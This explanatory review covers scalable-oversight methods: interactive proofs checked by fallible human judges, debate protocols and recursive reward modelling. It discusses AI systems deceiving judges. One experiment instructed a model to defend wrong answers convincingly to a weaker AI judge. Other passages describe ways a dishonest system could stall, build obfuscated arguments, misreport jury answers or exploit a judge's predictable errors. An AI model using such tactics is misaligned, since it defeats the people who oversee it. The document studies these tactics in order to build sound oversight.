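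In explanation protocols, the judge usually sees only the system's justification for a claim. The judge can still assess whether the justification supports the claim, but if the system reached its answer in another way, the judge learns less about how it will decide the next case.

AI judges scored these defences, so the experiment does not show what human judges can do. A person reviewed only the 352 cases in which the two AI judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed. The AI judges agreed in 89.6% of cases, but because failures were uncommon, they would have agreed about 70% of the time if each had marked 18% of defences as failures at random. For each of the two models that failed most often, the judges disagreed on about 30% of defences. The researchers attributed this partly, in the case of Llama 3.3, to a formatting problem that affected what the judges saw.

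The experiment covers part of the working definition, since the models had to give grounds and answer objections, and the AI judges assessed both. But Henselmans and colleagues did not plant flaws in the arguments to see whether the judges' scores would fall, and they did not ask anyone to accept or reject a decision. Two models could reach opposite conclusions about the same dilemma and both score highly. This is intentional, because reasonable people can disagree about these cases.

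The method is therefore better at finding indefensible arguments than at choosing between defensible ones. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that future tests should give a system a particular role and let the people its decision affects accept or reject its answers. They hope this would help distinguish a model that changes its position for a good reason from one that gives way to please the person asking.

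## Can a judge who makes mistakes still check a claim reliably?

The working definition of reasonable acceptance requires that the judge would have given a different verdict if the grounds had failed. For some claims, researchers can quantify this condition by calculating an upper limit on how often a judge would accept a false claim, even if the AI system tries to mislead the judge and the judge sometimes makes mistakes. The method comes from the study of interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science.

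### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, and checks the answers. Two groups of computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985.

Suppose Ana says that two unlabelled bottles contain different drinks, and Ben cannot taste any difference. Out of Ana's sight, Ben tosses a coin to decide which bottle to pour from, then has her taste the drink and say which bottle it came from. If both bottles contain the same drink, Ana can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If the drinks differ and she can taste it, she will be right every time. After ten right answers, Ben can be confident in a claim that he could not have established by himself.

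Soundness is an upper limit on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Completeness is a lower limit on the chance that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, meaning one who follows the protocol. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of tasks in which the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²³, or about 1 in 8 million. In five of them, an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim.

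Soundness limits how often the judge accepts a false claim. Unlike an accuracy figure from an experiment, this limit applies to every false claim of the relevant kind and every way of defending it. If the assumptions behind it hold, training a system to exploit the judge cannot raise the rate of false acceptance above the limit.

### A protocol for one person and one AI system

In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, replaces the algorithm with a person who may make mistakes. The paper uses an already trained AI model as the prover, whereas other researchers train models to give answers that are easier to check.

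In their main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The judge is the conference organiser, and the review goes as follows:

1. The claim, the schedule and the records of who is available stay the same throughout. If the AI system revises its answer, a new review begins.
2. Before the dialogue, the organiser lists every requirement that a schedule without conflicts must meet.
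3. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the AI system for the relevant records.
4. The organiser compares the answer with the original records. If the requirement holds, the check passes and adds evidence for the claim.
5. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim immediately.
6. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold chosen in advance.
7. If the organiser runs out of rounds before then, the verdict is rejection.

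Suppose one requirement is that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, a correctly executed check will fail whatever the AI system answers.

This is a kind of consultancy, since one AI system answers one judge's questions. But unlike Michael and colleagues' judges, the organiser doesn't need to suspect a problem to find it. The list is complete and the checks are chosen at random, so the AI system cannot steer the organiser away from Lee's sessions.

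### How passed checks add up

A passed check is evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, however the AI system answers. Let *c* be the lowest chance that the judge executes the check correctly. With a fallible judge, a false claim passes with a probability of at most:

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

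This formula allows for the worst case, in which every mistake by the judge lets a false claim through. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The judge accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If *δ* is 5%, the threshold is 20.

The evidence behaves like the money of someone who bets everything on each check. If the claim is false, the bets are fair at best, because a pass multiplies the money by 1/*q̄* and has a probability of at most *q̄*. A person who starts with £1 and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The judge can therefore accept the claim as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold, without fixing the number of checks in advance.

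### The two guarantees and what they assume

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for each kind of claim. The judge accepts a false claim with a probability of at most *δ*, whatever strategy the AI system uses. If the claim is true and the AI system is honest, the judge accepts it with a probability of at least:

*a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ

A review without errors would reach the threshold in *k* rounds. In each round, the AI system gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a*, and the judge checks it correctly with probability at least *c*. The guarantees do not require mistakes in different rounds to be independent.

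Anyone who applies the protocol has to supply the following:

- a claim that is definitely true or false;
- checks with a justified value of *q*, which must hold after any dialogue and against any strategy;
- a justified value of *c*, which must hold even when the AI system gives accurate answers in a confusing form;
- for the guarantee about true claims, a justified value of *a* and enough rounds to reach the threshold.

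In the schedule example, *q* follows from drawing requirements at random from a complete list. The values of *a* and *c* are harder to justify. An organiser who reads 98% of records correctly on average may do much worse when tired or when the AI system presents the records badly, so that average does not establish *c*. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do such reviews reliably.

The guarantee about false claims holds even if the AI system is dishonest, but the guarantee about true claims requires honesty, because a system can always get a true claim rejected by refusing to supply the right records.

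### A schedule with 20 requirements

Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements, the judge misreads 2% of checks, and the AI system always supplies the right records. The judge picks a requirement at random for each check and may pick the same one again.

If every false schedule breaks at least a quarter of the requirements, at most 75% of draws land on a requirement that holds. Another 0.5% land on a broken one that the judge misreads, so *q̄* is 0.755. A false schedule passes 11 checks with probability at most 0.755¹¹, or 4.5%. A true schedule passes if the judge reads all 11 correctly, which happens with probability 0.98¹¹, or 80%.

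If a false schedule might break only one requirement, *q̄* is 0.951 and the judge needs 60 passed checks to get below 5%. The alternative is to read the whole list once:

| Fewest requirements a false schedule breaks | Review | False schedules accepted, at most | True schedules accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 random checks | 4.5% | 80% |
| 1 | 60 random checks | 4.9% | 30% |
| 1 | All 20 requirements, once each | 2% | 67% |

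When a schedule may have a single conflict, 60 random checks take three times as much work as reading all 20 requirements and give worse results for both true and false schedules. This is partly because random draws repeat, so after 60 draws there is still a 4.6% chance that the judge has never checked the broken requirement. Even without repeats, the judge would have to check all 20 to bring that chance below 5%.

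Each extra check also gives a true schedule another chance to fail. If the judge wants to accept at most 5% of false schedules and at least 80% of true ones, 11 is the only number of checks that works in the first case. With a misreading rate of 3%, no number of checks would work.

A judge who reads the whole list and rejects after one failed check will often reject true schedules. The judge could instead reread any requirement that seems to fail and reject the schedule only if it fails again. If mistakes on the two readings are independent, the judge then accepts 99% of true schedules and at most 4% of false ones. But they may not be independent, because a person may well misread the same record twice. Rereading also changes the protocol, so the guarantees that Zhang and colleagues proved do not cover it.

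Each of these percentages is a share of either the false schedules or the true ones, but a judge may care more about the share of accepted schedules that are false. If only one schedule in ten were true, up to a third of those accepted after 11 checks could be false.

### People may miss rare errors more often

The example assumes that the judge is equally reliable whether errors are common or rare. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, gives reason to doubt this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30–40% when they were rare. Professional searchers show a similar pattern.

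People in these experiments seem to need more evidence before reporting a target they do not expect. In several studies, this happened only when people received feedback on their accuracy, perhaps because the feedback confirmed that there was usually nothing to find. An organiser who approves many good schedules and hears each time that the verdict was right might become less alert in the same way.

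A judge who missed 30% of broken requirements could accept 30% of schedules with a single conflict after reading the whole list once, up from 2%. If a quarter of the requirements were broken, the same judge could accept 12% of schedules after 11 random checks. Comparing two times in a timetable is different from searching an image, so these rates may not carry over. An experimenter could measure the judge's actual rate by planting conflicts in some schedules. This might also help the judge stay alert, since Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which short periods with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards.

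### Errors that are spread out or amplified

Spot checks save work when a false claim must contain many errors, or when a test makes a single error show up often. An opponent who knew about Lee's overlapping sessions could also point them out, which is one reason researchers study proofs with two competing debaters.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove that spot checks are enough to verify a long computation that relies on many human judgements, if the computation is robust. Robust means that the result stays the same when up to a share *ε* of the judgements are wrong. In their model, an efficient algorithm checks an AI system's report of the result while consulting people as rarely as possible. To change the result, the AI system must misreport more than a share *ε* of the judgements, and 2/*ε* random checks will miss every wrong answer at most 14% of the time. The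 human judgements define what is correct, so the model does not include a judge who misreads.

If a result still holds when 1% of the judgements are wrong, 200 checks are enough, whether the computation uses a thousand judgements or a million. But if the result depends on every judgement being right, the algorithm may have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human mistakes, but may not help when one flaw makes the whole claim false. Suppose five people review each of 100 clauses in a contract, and the contract is acceptable only if a majority approves each clause. An AI system could hide one bad clause by misreporting three of the 500 answers.

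Some mathematical tests make a single error easier to detect. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 20 rows and 20 columns, and gets one of the 400 entries in the result wrong. A judge who recalculates one entry at random has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the mistake. In Freivalds' check, the judge tosses a coin for each column of the result and adds up the columns that got heads. The judge can calculate what this sum should be from the original tables without multiplying them in full. Since a coin toss decides whether the sum includes the wrong entry, each check has a 1 in 2 chance of exposing it. If several entries are wrong, their errors may partly cancel out, but the chance is still at least 1 in 2.

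Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with multiplying the tables in full, using the same total effort and an exact calculator. They assumed that each small check was much less demanding:

| Review | False results accepted, at most | True results accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Only the five checks meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. The researchers chose the human reliability figures as an illustration, and changing them can change the conclusion. Full multiplication also met both targets when they halved its assumed mental load.

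### Why a clarifying question is not evidence

An organiser might ask the AI system why it put the keynote in the morning. The answer could be sensible whether or not Lee has overlapping sessions, so it should not make the organiser more confident that there are no conflicts. Likewise, Ana could describe the flavours of the two drinks in detail even if the drinks were the same.

In the protocol, a clarifying question uses up a round without changing the evidence, but it can still be worthwhile because the answer may show the judge what to check next. With an ordinary explanation, the judge can feel more certain after every reply, even if none of the replies could have exposed an error.

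Following up suspicions creates a similar problem, because the AI system's answers influence what the judge finds suspicious. Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing follow-up questions with random ones. In each round, with a probability set in advance, the judge asks about a randomly drawn requirement, and otherwise follows up something from the dialogue. The AI system sees only the question, so it cannot tell which kind it is answering.

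A passed check then provides only as much evidence as the random questions justify. In the case where at least a quarter of the requirements are broken, a judge who draws at random half the time would need 23 passed checks instead of 11, and the guaranteed acceptance of true schedules would fall from 80% to 63%. Good follow-up questions may catch more errors than this, but the judge cannot rely on this without knowing how often they do.

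### Why the default verdict is rejection

The protocol rejects a claim if time runs out, so an AI system cannot win by stalling. If the judge accepted by default instead, a system with a false claim could win by giving slow, vague answers to clarifying questions until no rounds were left. The protocol also rejects a claim if the system's message exceeds a length limit, so the system cannot win by giving the judge too much to read.

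In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a schedule has 100 requirements, the judge executes 90% of checks correctly, and there is time for 20 rounds. If a false schedule may break only one requirement, a schedule must pass 332 random checks to bring false acceptance down to 5%. A judge who accepted after 20 passed checks could let through up to 83% of schedules with a single conflict. Under the protocol, the judge rejects every schedule by default because 20 rounds are too few.

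A judge who rejects every claim is perfectly sound but useless, because they never accept a true one, so a soundness figure should be reported with a completeness figure. Since rejection by default does not show that a claim is false, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an interface could report whether a check failed or the rounds ran out.

To check this schedule, the judge probably needs more time or better tools. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would take less than a third as many checks as the random method, but the judge would need a rule for handling misreadings.

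### Simulations with AI judges

Zhang and colleagues also analysed dialogues without human participants, in which one AI model defended an answer and another acted as the judge. Most of the data came from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), in which the first model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five claims that the judge could check separately. The judge could accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim, and the first model could change its answer.

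Sedoc and colleagues said that the formal guarantees do not apply to these dialogues. The AI judge had no prescribed checks with known error rates and no evidence threshold, and it could accept an answer without asking anything. The results show only whether answers that survived this kind of questioning were more likely to be right.

The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge. The table shows how often the judge accepted the first model's initial answer without the model changing it:

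| Questions | Model answering | Model judging | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
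| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a useful judge on the first set of questions, but on the harder set it accepted wrong answers at least as readily as correct ones. It may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the steps that mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished correct answers from wrong ones on the harder set, but only 59% of the answers it accepted without a change were correct.

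In another test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers and told it to defend wrong ones. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.307).

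Haiku accepted 6–9% of deliberate falsehoods, compared with 15% of Sonnet's own mistakes. This difference doesn't show that honest mistakes are more convincing than lies, because Sonnet probably made its mistakes mainly on difficult questions but lied about all 198, including easy ones. The test also covered only two sets of instructions, so a system trained to deceive this judge might succeed more often.

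### Claims without suitable checks

The guarantees apply only to the claim the judge checks. A schedule can match every availability record and still fail because a record is wrong. Contested claims may have no definite answer to check. Other claims have one, but the evidence is unavailable or the claim covers too many cases, such as an AI system's claim that a program will behave correctly on every possible input.

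The algorithm by Chen and colleagues has a related limit, because it needs a description of the computation that the AI system is supposed to carry out, even if the algorithm could not carry it out itself. They leave open how to check tasks that people do not know how to describe, which include many of the tasks researchers want scalable oversight for.

Suppose an AI system claims that a plan for a new kind of power station is safe. Engineers can test many parts of that claim, but they have no complete list of the ways the plan might fail, so they cannot sample them at random. Even if they asked 50 searching questions and got a good answer to each, they could not calculate how often an unsafe plan would have passed.

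## What do the theoretical guarantees for debate promise the judge?

In a debate, the engineers assessing the power station would not need a list of every way the plan might fail, because an opponent who knew of a fault could point it out. Researchers have proved several theorems about when this works, each with its own assumptions about the judge, the debaters and the argument.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

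Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below one million. The judge cannot count them all but can add, and can test a single number. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states the total for the whole range and for each half of it.
2. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the total.
3. If the total is wrong, at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which.
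4. Alice divides that half in two, and the debaters repeat the process.
5. After about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime.

Bob has no winning reply if Alice's total is correct, but if it is wrong, he can trace the error to a single number. The judge can then settle a question about a million numbers by doing some addition and checking one of them.

Lying is hard here because one false total commits Alice to further false totals. Commitment also helped the honest program in the experiment with handwritten digits. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of games when the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% otherwise.

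Other questions may be harder to break into parts. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether the method would give the right result when the judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence instead of adding numbers. They also found that in simulations involving chance, Alice could choose each "random" event so that every step looked plausible but the final outcome was extremely unlikely.

### What the complexity result assumes about the judge

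To generalise the argument, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*. The program runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The longer the debate, the harder the problems this limited judge can settle:

| What the judge receives | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
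| The question *q* alone | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One statement *x* from Alice | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Alice's statement and Bob's reply *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of alternating statements | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means that Alice can find a statement, and ∀ means that the statement works whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation would take too long to run in practice. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

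The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge applies its rule without mistakes and that the designer can choose a different rule for each problem. A developer cannot choose how human judges reason, so Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy. They thought that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability would limit debate, and that researchers would need experiments to learn whether people reach that level.

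Even a single step may be hard for a person to judge. In a debate about a long mathematical proof, the final disagreement might involve terms the judge has never seen. The judge could still check whether the conclusion follows from premises that both sides accept, but Irving and colleagues did not know how well people would do this. They also wondered how well people who could understand only three statements at a time would judge a debate of 100 statements.

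### When the most persuasive answer is wrong

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. The researcher works out which answers the debaters would give if both played as well as possible, then measures how far those answers could be from the truth. A design may do badly by this measure even if judges are usually right in experiments, because those debaters may have been poor liars.

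Kovařík and Carey studied a simple model in which the debaters take turns revealing facts they cannot lie about, and the judge updates probabilities correctly after each one. In *N* rounds, each debater reveals *N* facts. If the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and the true answer wins. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as possible, even though the judge reasons correctly.

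Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a plan is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound, the judge initially gives each part a 50% chance, and the debate lasts five rounds. All ten parts are in fact sound. The honest debater shows this for five of them, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. After five rounds, the judge gives the plan a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of being safe.

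In other debates, the judge's opinion never settles. If the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, a judge who has seen nine of them may be no closer to the answer than at the start. A judge who expects most switches to be off may be confident after every statement but change sides each time a switch turns out to be on. A dishonest debater can also use one turn to raise a false problem that the opponent needs several turns to refute, and the debate may end before the opponent has finished.

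Kovařík and Carey suggested that if reversing the order in which the debaters speak makes a large difference to their scores, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. Speaking last is an advantage in their model, but in real debates first impressions may favour the first speaker, as they perhaps did in the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used.

The judge in this model does not consider why a debater revealed one fact and not another. A shrewder judge of the ten-part plan might notice that the opponent never pointed to an unsound part and conclude that there probably isn't one. Debate relies on this kind of inference, which is only as good as the opponent's ability to find faults.

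### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics questions between people, with other people judging. They changed the rules to prevent several tricks. For example, if a debater used a vague term and later changed its meaning, the opponent could question one of that debater's teammates who had not seen the later part of the debate. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often make a long argument for an answer that both sides knew was wrong, without either side knowing where the mistake was.

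Barnes and Christiano illustrated the idea with a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime but cannot factor. The dishonest debater picks a value *X* and claims both that the number has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without finding a factor.

A debater can extend such an argument to whatever length is necessary. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. Splitting each in a similar way produces four claims, one of which is false, and after seven rounds there are 128.

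Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. The honest side knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the judge examines the step and finds nothing wrong.

The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and a dishonest opponent was only pretending to know of a mistake. Suppose the judge initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. The table shows how slowly further checks help:

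| Different steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 20 | 55.6% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
| 95 | 95.2% |

After one check, the judge has no good reason to accept or reject the argument. Of 100 flawed arguments of this kind, 99 would also pass, so passing is weak evidence that the argument is sound. The only reason to reject it is that there may be a mistake somewhere, which an opponent can say about any long argument. The judge can withhold judgement in a single case, but a developer who rewards such arguments in training encourages obfuscation.

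Judges cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. In the physics debates, the debaters had written out less than half of one honest argument and already had about 30 claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is trustworthy only when an argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

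The evidence for how often this happens is limited. Michael and colleagues described the physics debates as small-scale and noted that they included no quoted evidence or questions from the judge. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less clearly useful in debates without a fixed structure, because dishonest debaters had simpler ways to confuse the judge.

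### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol that limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In its simplest form:

1. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob goes through the steps and predicts how a person would judge each one.
3. Bob points to a step that a person would reject, if there is one.
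4. The judge checks only that step.

An honest debater can find the mistake in a 100-step argument by checking all 100 steps. Its work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, and that much work is enough to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

People sometimes disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice predicts the share of people who would give each answer. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must decide whether a study has a clear flaw. If Alice predicts that 75% of people would see a flaw and Bob objects, human raters answer the question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

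In this version, Alice and Bob generate the random events together, which prevents Alice from choosing convenient ones. The judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time if Alice is honest, and a false claim at most 40% of the time if Bob is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

A fixed number of human judgements may still be large. The number depends on *K*, which describes how strongly the final result can change when people's answers change slightly. Even if *K* is 1, the published protocol needs millions of judgements, because it tests whether Alice's prediction is within one sixth of a percentage point of the raters' answers. The proof shows that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but not that it is practical. A version that needs fewer judgements may exist.

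The protocol also requires Alice to write out an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be able to do a short calculation even when the version a person could check is far too long to write. Bob must predict human judgements very accurately. The proof treats those judgements as the standard of correctness, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

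### Making the other side find the error

To avoid writing everything out, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed which side has to locate a mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
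4. The debaters divide that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

With the flawed 100-step argument, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being right, which accurately describes what he knows. Alice has to find a step for which this estimate is wrong. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't do this reliably, so Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can always give estimates that she cannot beat on average.

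The drawback is that some true claims become hard to defend. Suppose all 100 steps are right and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can again give each step a 99% chance of being right. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to correct. But if the steps were independent, these estimates would imply only a 37% chance that all 100 are right.

The guarantee for true claims therefore applies only if Alice can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if these probabilities change very slightly. For example, Alice could use many tests to argue that a piece of code works. Bob might doubt any one of them, but together they could still make a strong case. If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can win even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this because the protocol cannot separate true unstable arguments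 from false ones.

The guarantee against false claims requires a suitable Bob but not stability. The researchers proved that a suitable Bob exists for any given Alice, but not that training will find one. Their July 2026 version corrects an error that a faulty definition of stability caused in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

### How many judgements does a debate need?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict.

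In this method, Alice records the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob identifies one that is wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob chose, its recorded result and its two inputs. For a calculation with *m* operations, this takes at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs about 20 bits for an input of that size, however complex the problem is, but this is better understood as a minimum because their own method may need more for a longer calculation. Choosing at random which bits to read reduces this number by at most about three, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

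Most of these bits only show the judge where to look. Counting them is a poor guide to human effort when the disputed step is difficult. For example, whether a medical study has a serious flaw is a single bit, but finding the answer might take an expert all day. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong operation and obfuscated arguments do not arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how the number of bits would change with realistic debaters, or when the judge has to consult people about their values.

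### Judges who make predictable mistakes

If a whole debate comes down to one step, a mistake about that step decides the verdict. Occasional random mistakes by the judge might be tolerable, but the debaters choose the step, and training rewards them for choosing steps that the judge gets wrong.

The digit experiment is a small example. The judge program's mistakes were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but when a dishonest debater chose some of the pixels, the lies that succeeded were mostly that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement that varies with context as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision and call for more research on it by cognitive and social scientists.

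People's error rate on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to their error rate in a debate. The developer can see which questions the debaters put to the judge, but also needs to know how often people answer those questions correctly.

A protocol could allow for the judge's unknown mistakes by letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of possible questions, such as 1%. Alice would then need an argument that still works if any 1% of the judge's answers are wrong. With unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when such an argument exists. This protects the judge if the true error rate is below 1%, measured over the right set of questions. But a true claim that depends on a single judgement would always lose, because Bob could overrule it. The developer would also have to estimate the error rate on questions whose correct answers nobody knows.

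Irving and colleagues suggested improving the judging by training judges, giving them better instructions, giving more weight to those who judge well, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. Barnes and Christiano had to screen their judges, because people they recruited online often seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly. They accepted only those who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test.

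Another of Irving and colleagues' suggestions was to use a jury of several randomly chosen judges, which helps only if the judges' mistakes differ. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a jury's errors when the mistakes are related:

variance = *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

In this formula, *K* is the number of judges, *ε* is each judge's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. By this measure, *K* judges are equivalent to *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, nine judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than five.

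AI judges can share far more of their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models on one benchmark. Even at 0.66, a jury of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent judges. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

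Human judges may differ more, especially if the developer recruits people with different backgrounds. But the juries in Carro and colleagues' experiment were usually wrong when most members had started with the same mistaken belief. Training a system against a jury's verdicts also rewards arguments that mislead most of the jurors.

### Equilibrium play and a particular verdict

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a prover-estimator debate protocol successful if the prover answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy. This guarantee describes the result of ideal training. A developer can use it to learn which behaviour the rewards favour, but a judge can't use it to tell whether the verdict in a particular debate is right.

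Real training may never reach an equilibrium, or may not stay at one. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Even at equilibrium, a system that was right about 99.9% of 100,000 questions would be wrong about 100 of them, and the judge might see nothing unusual in those debates.

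The simplest form of doubly-efficient debate comes closer to guaranteeing each verdict. If the debater defending the truth follows the honest strategy, the judge always reaches the right verdict, whatever the other debater does. But the judge cannot tell from one debate whether either debater followed that strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proposed that no person should judge debates once training is over. The user would instead trust one debater's answer unless the other objected.

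Bob's silence is good evidence only if Bob would have objected to a wrong answer. The conference organiser's random checks gave some protection that did not depend on any AI system being honest or capable, whereas a judge in a debate depends on the opponent for much of that protection. A developer can plant mistakes in some of Alice's arguments and measure how often Bob finds them. A high rate would give the judge some reason to trust Bob's silence about similar mistakes, but less reason to trust it about kinds of mistakes the developer did not think to plant.

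## What counts as success in recursive reward modelling?

In recursive reward modelling, the judge has assistants instead of an opponent. Leike and colleagues based the method on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. "Easier" could mean less effort or fewer insights.

### Two levels of help with one report

Suppose an AI agent writes a 200-page report on whether a town should replace its water pipes. To rate it unaided, a person would have to read all of it and look up hundreds of sources. With two levels of agents, training could go as follows:

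1. The developer trains an assistant, *A*₁, to check whether a source supports a sentence and to summarise a section. A person can rate this help alone, by reading one source or one section.
2. A more capable agent, *A*₂, writes the report.
3. *A*₁ checks the report's sources and summarises its sections.
4. The person reads the checks and summaries, looks up anything that seems doubtful, and rates the report.
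5. The rating becomes the reward for *A*₂.

At a third level, *A*₃ might draw up a twenty-year plan for the town's water supply, and *A*₂ would write a report to help the person judge the plan.

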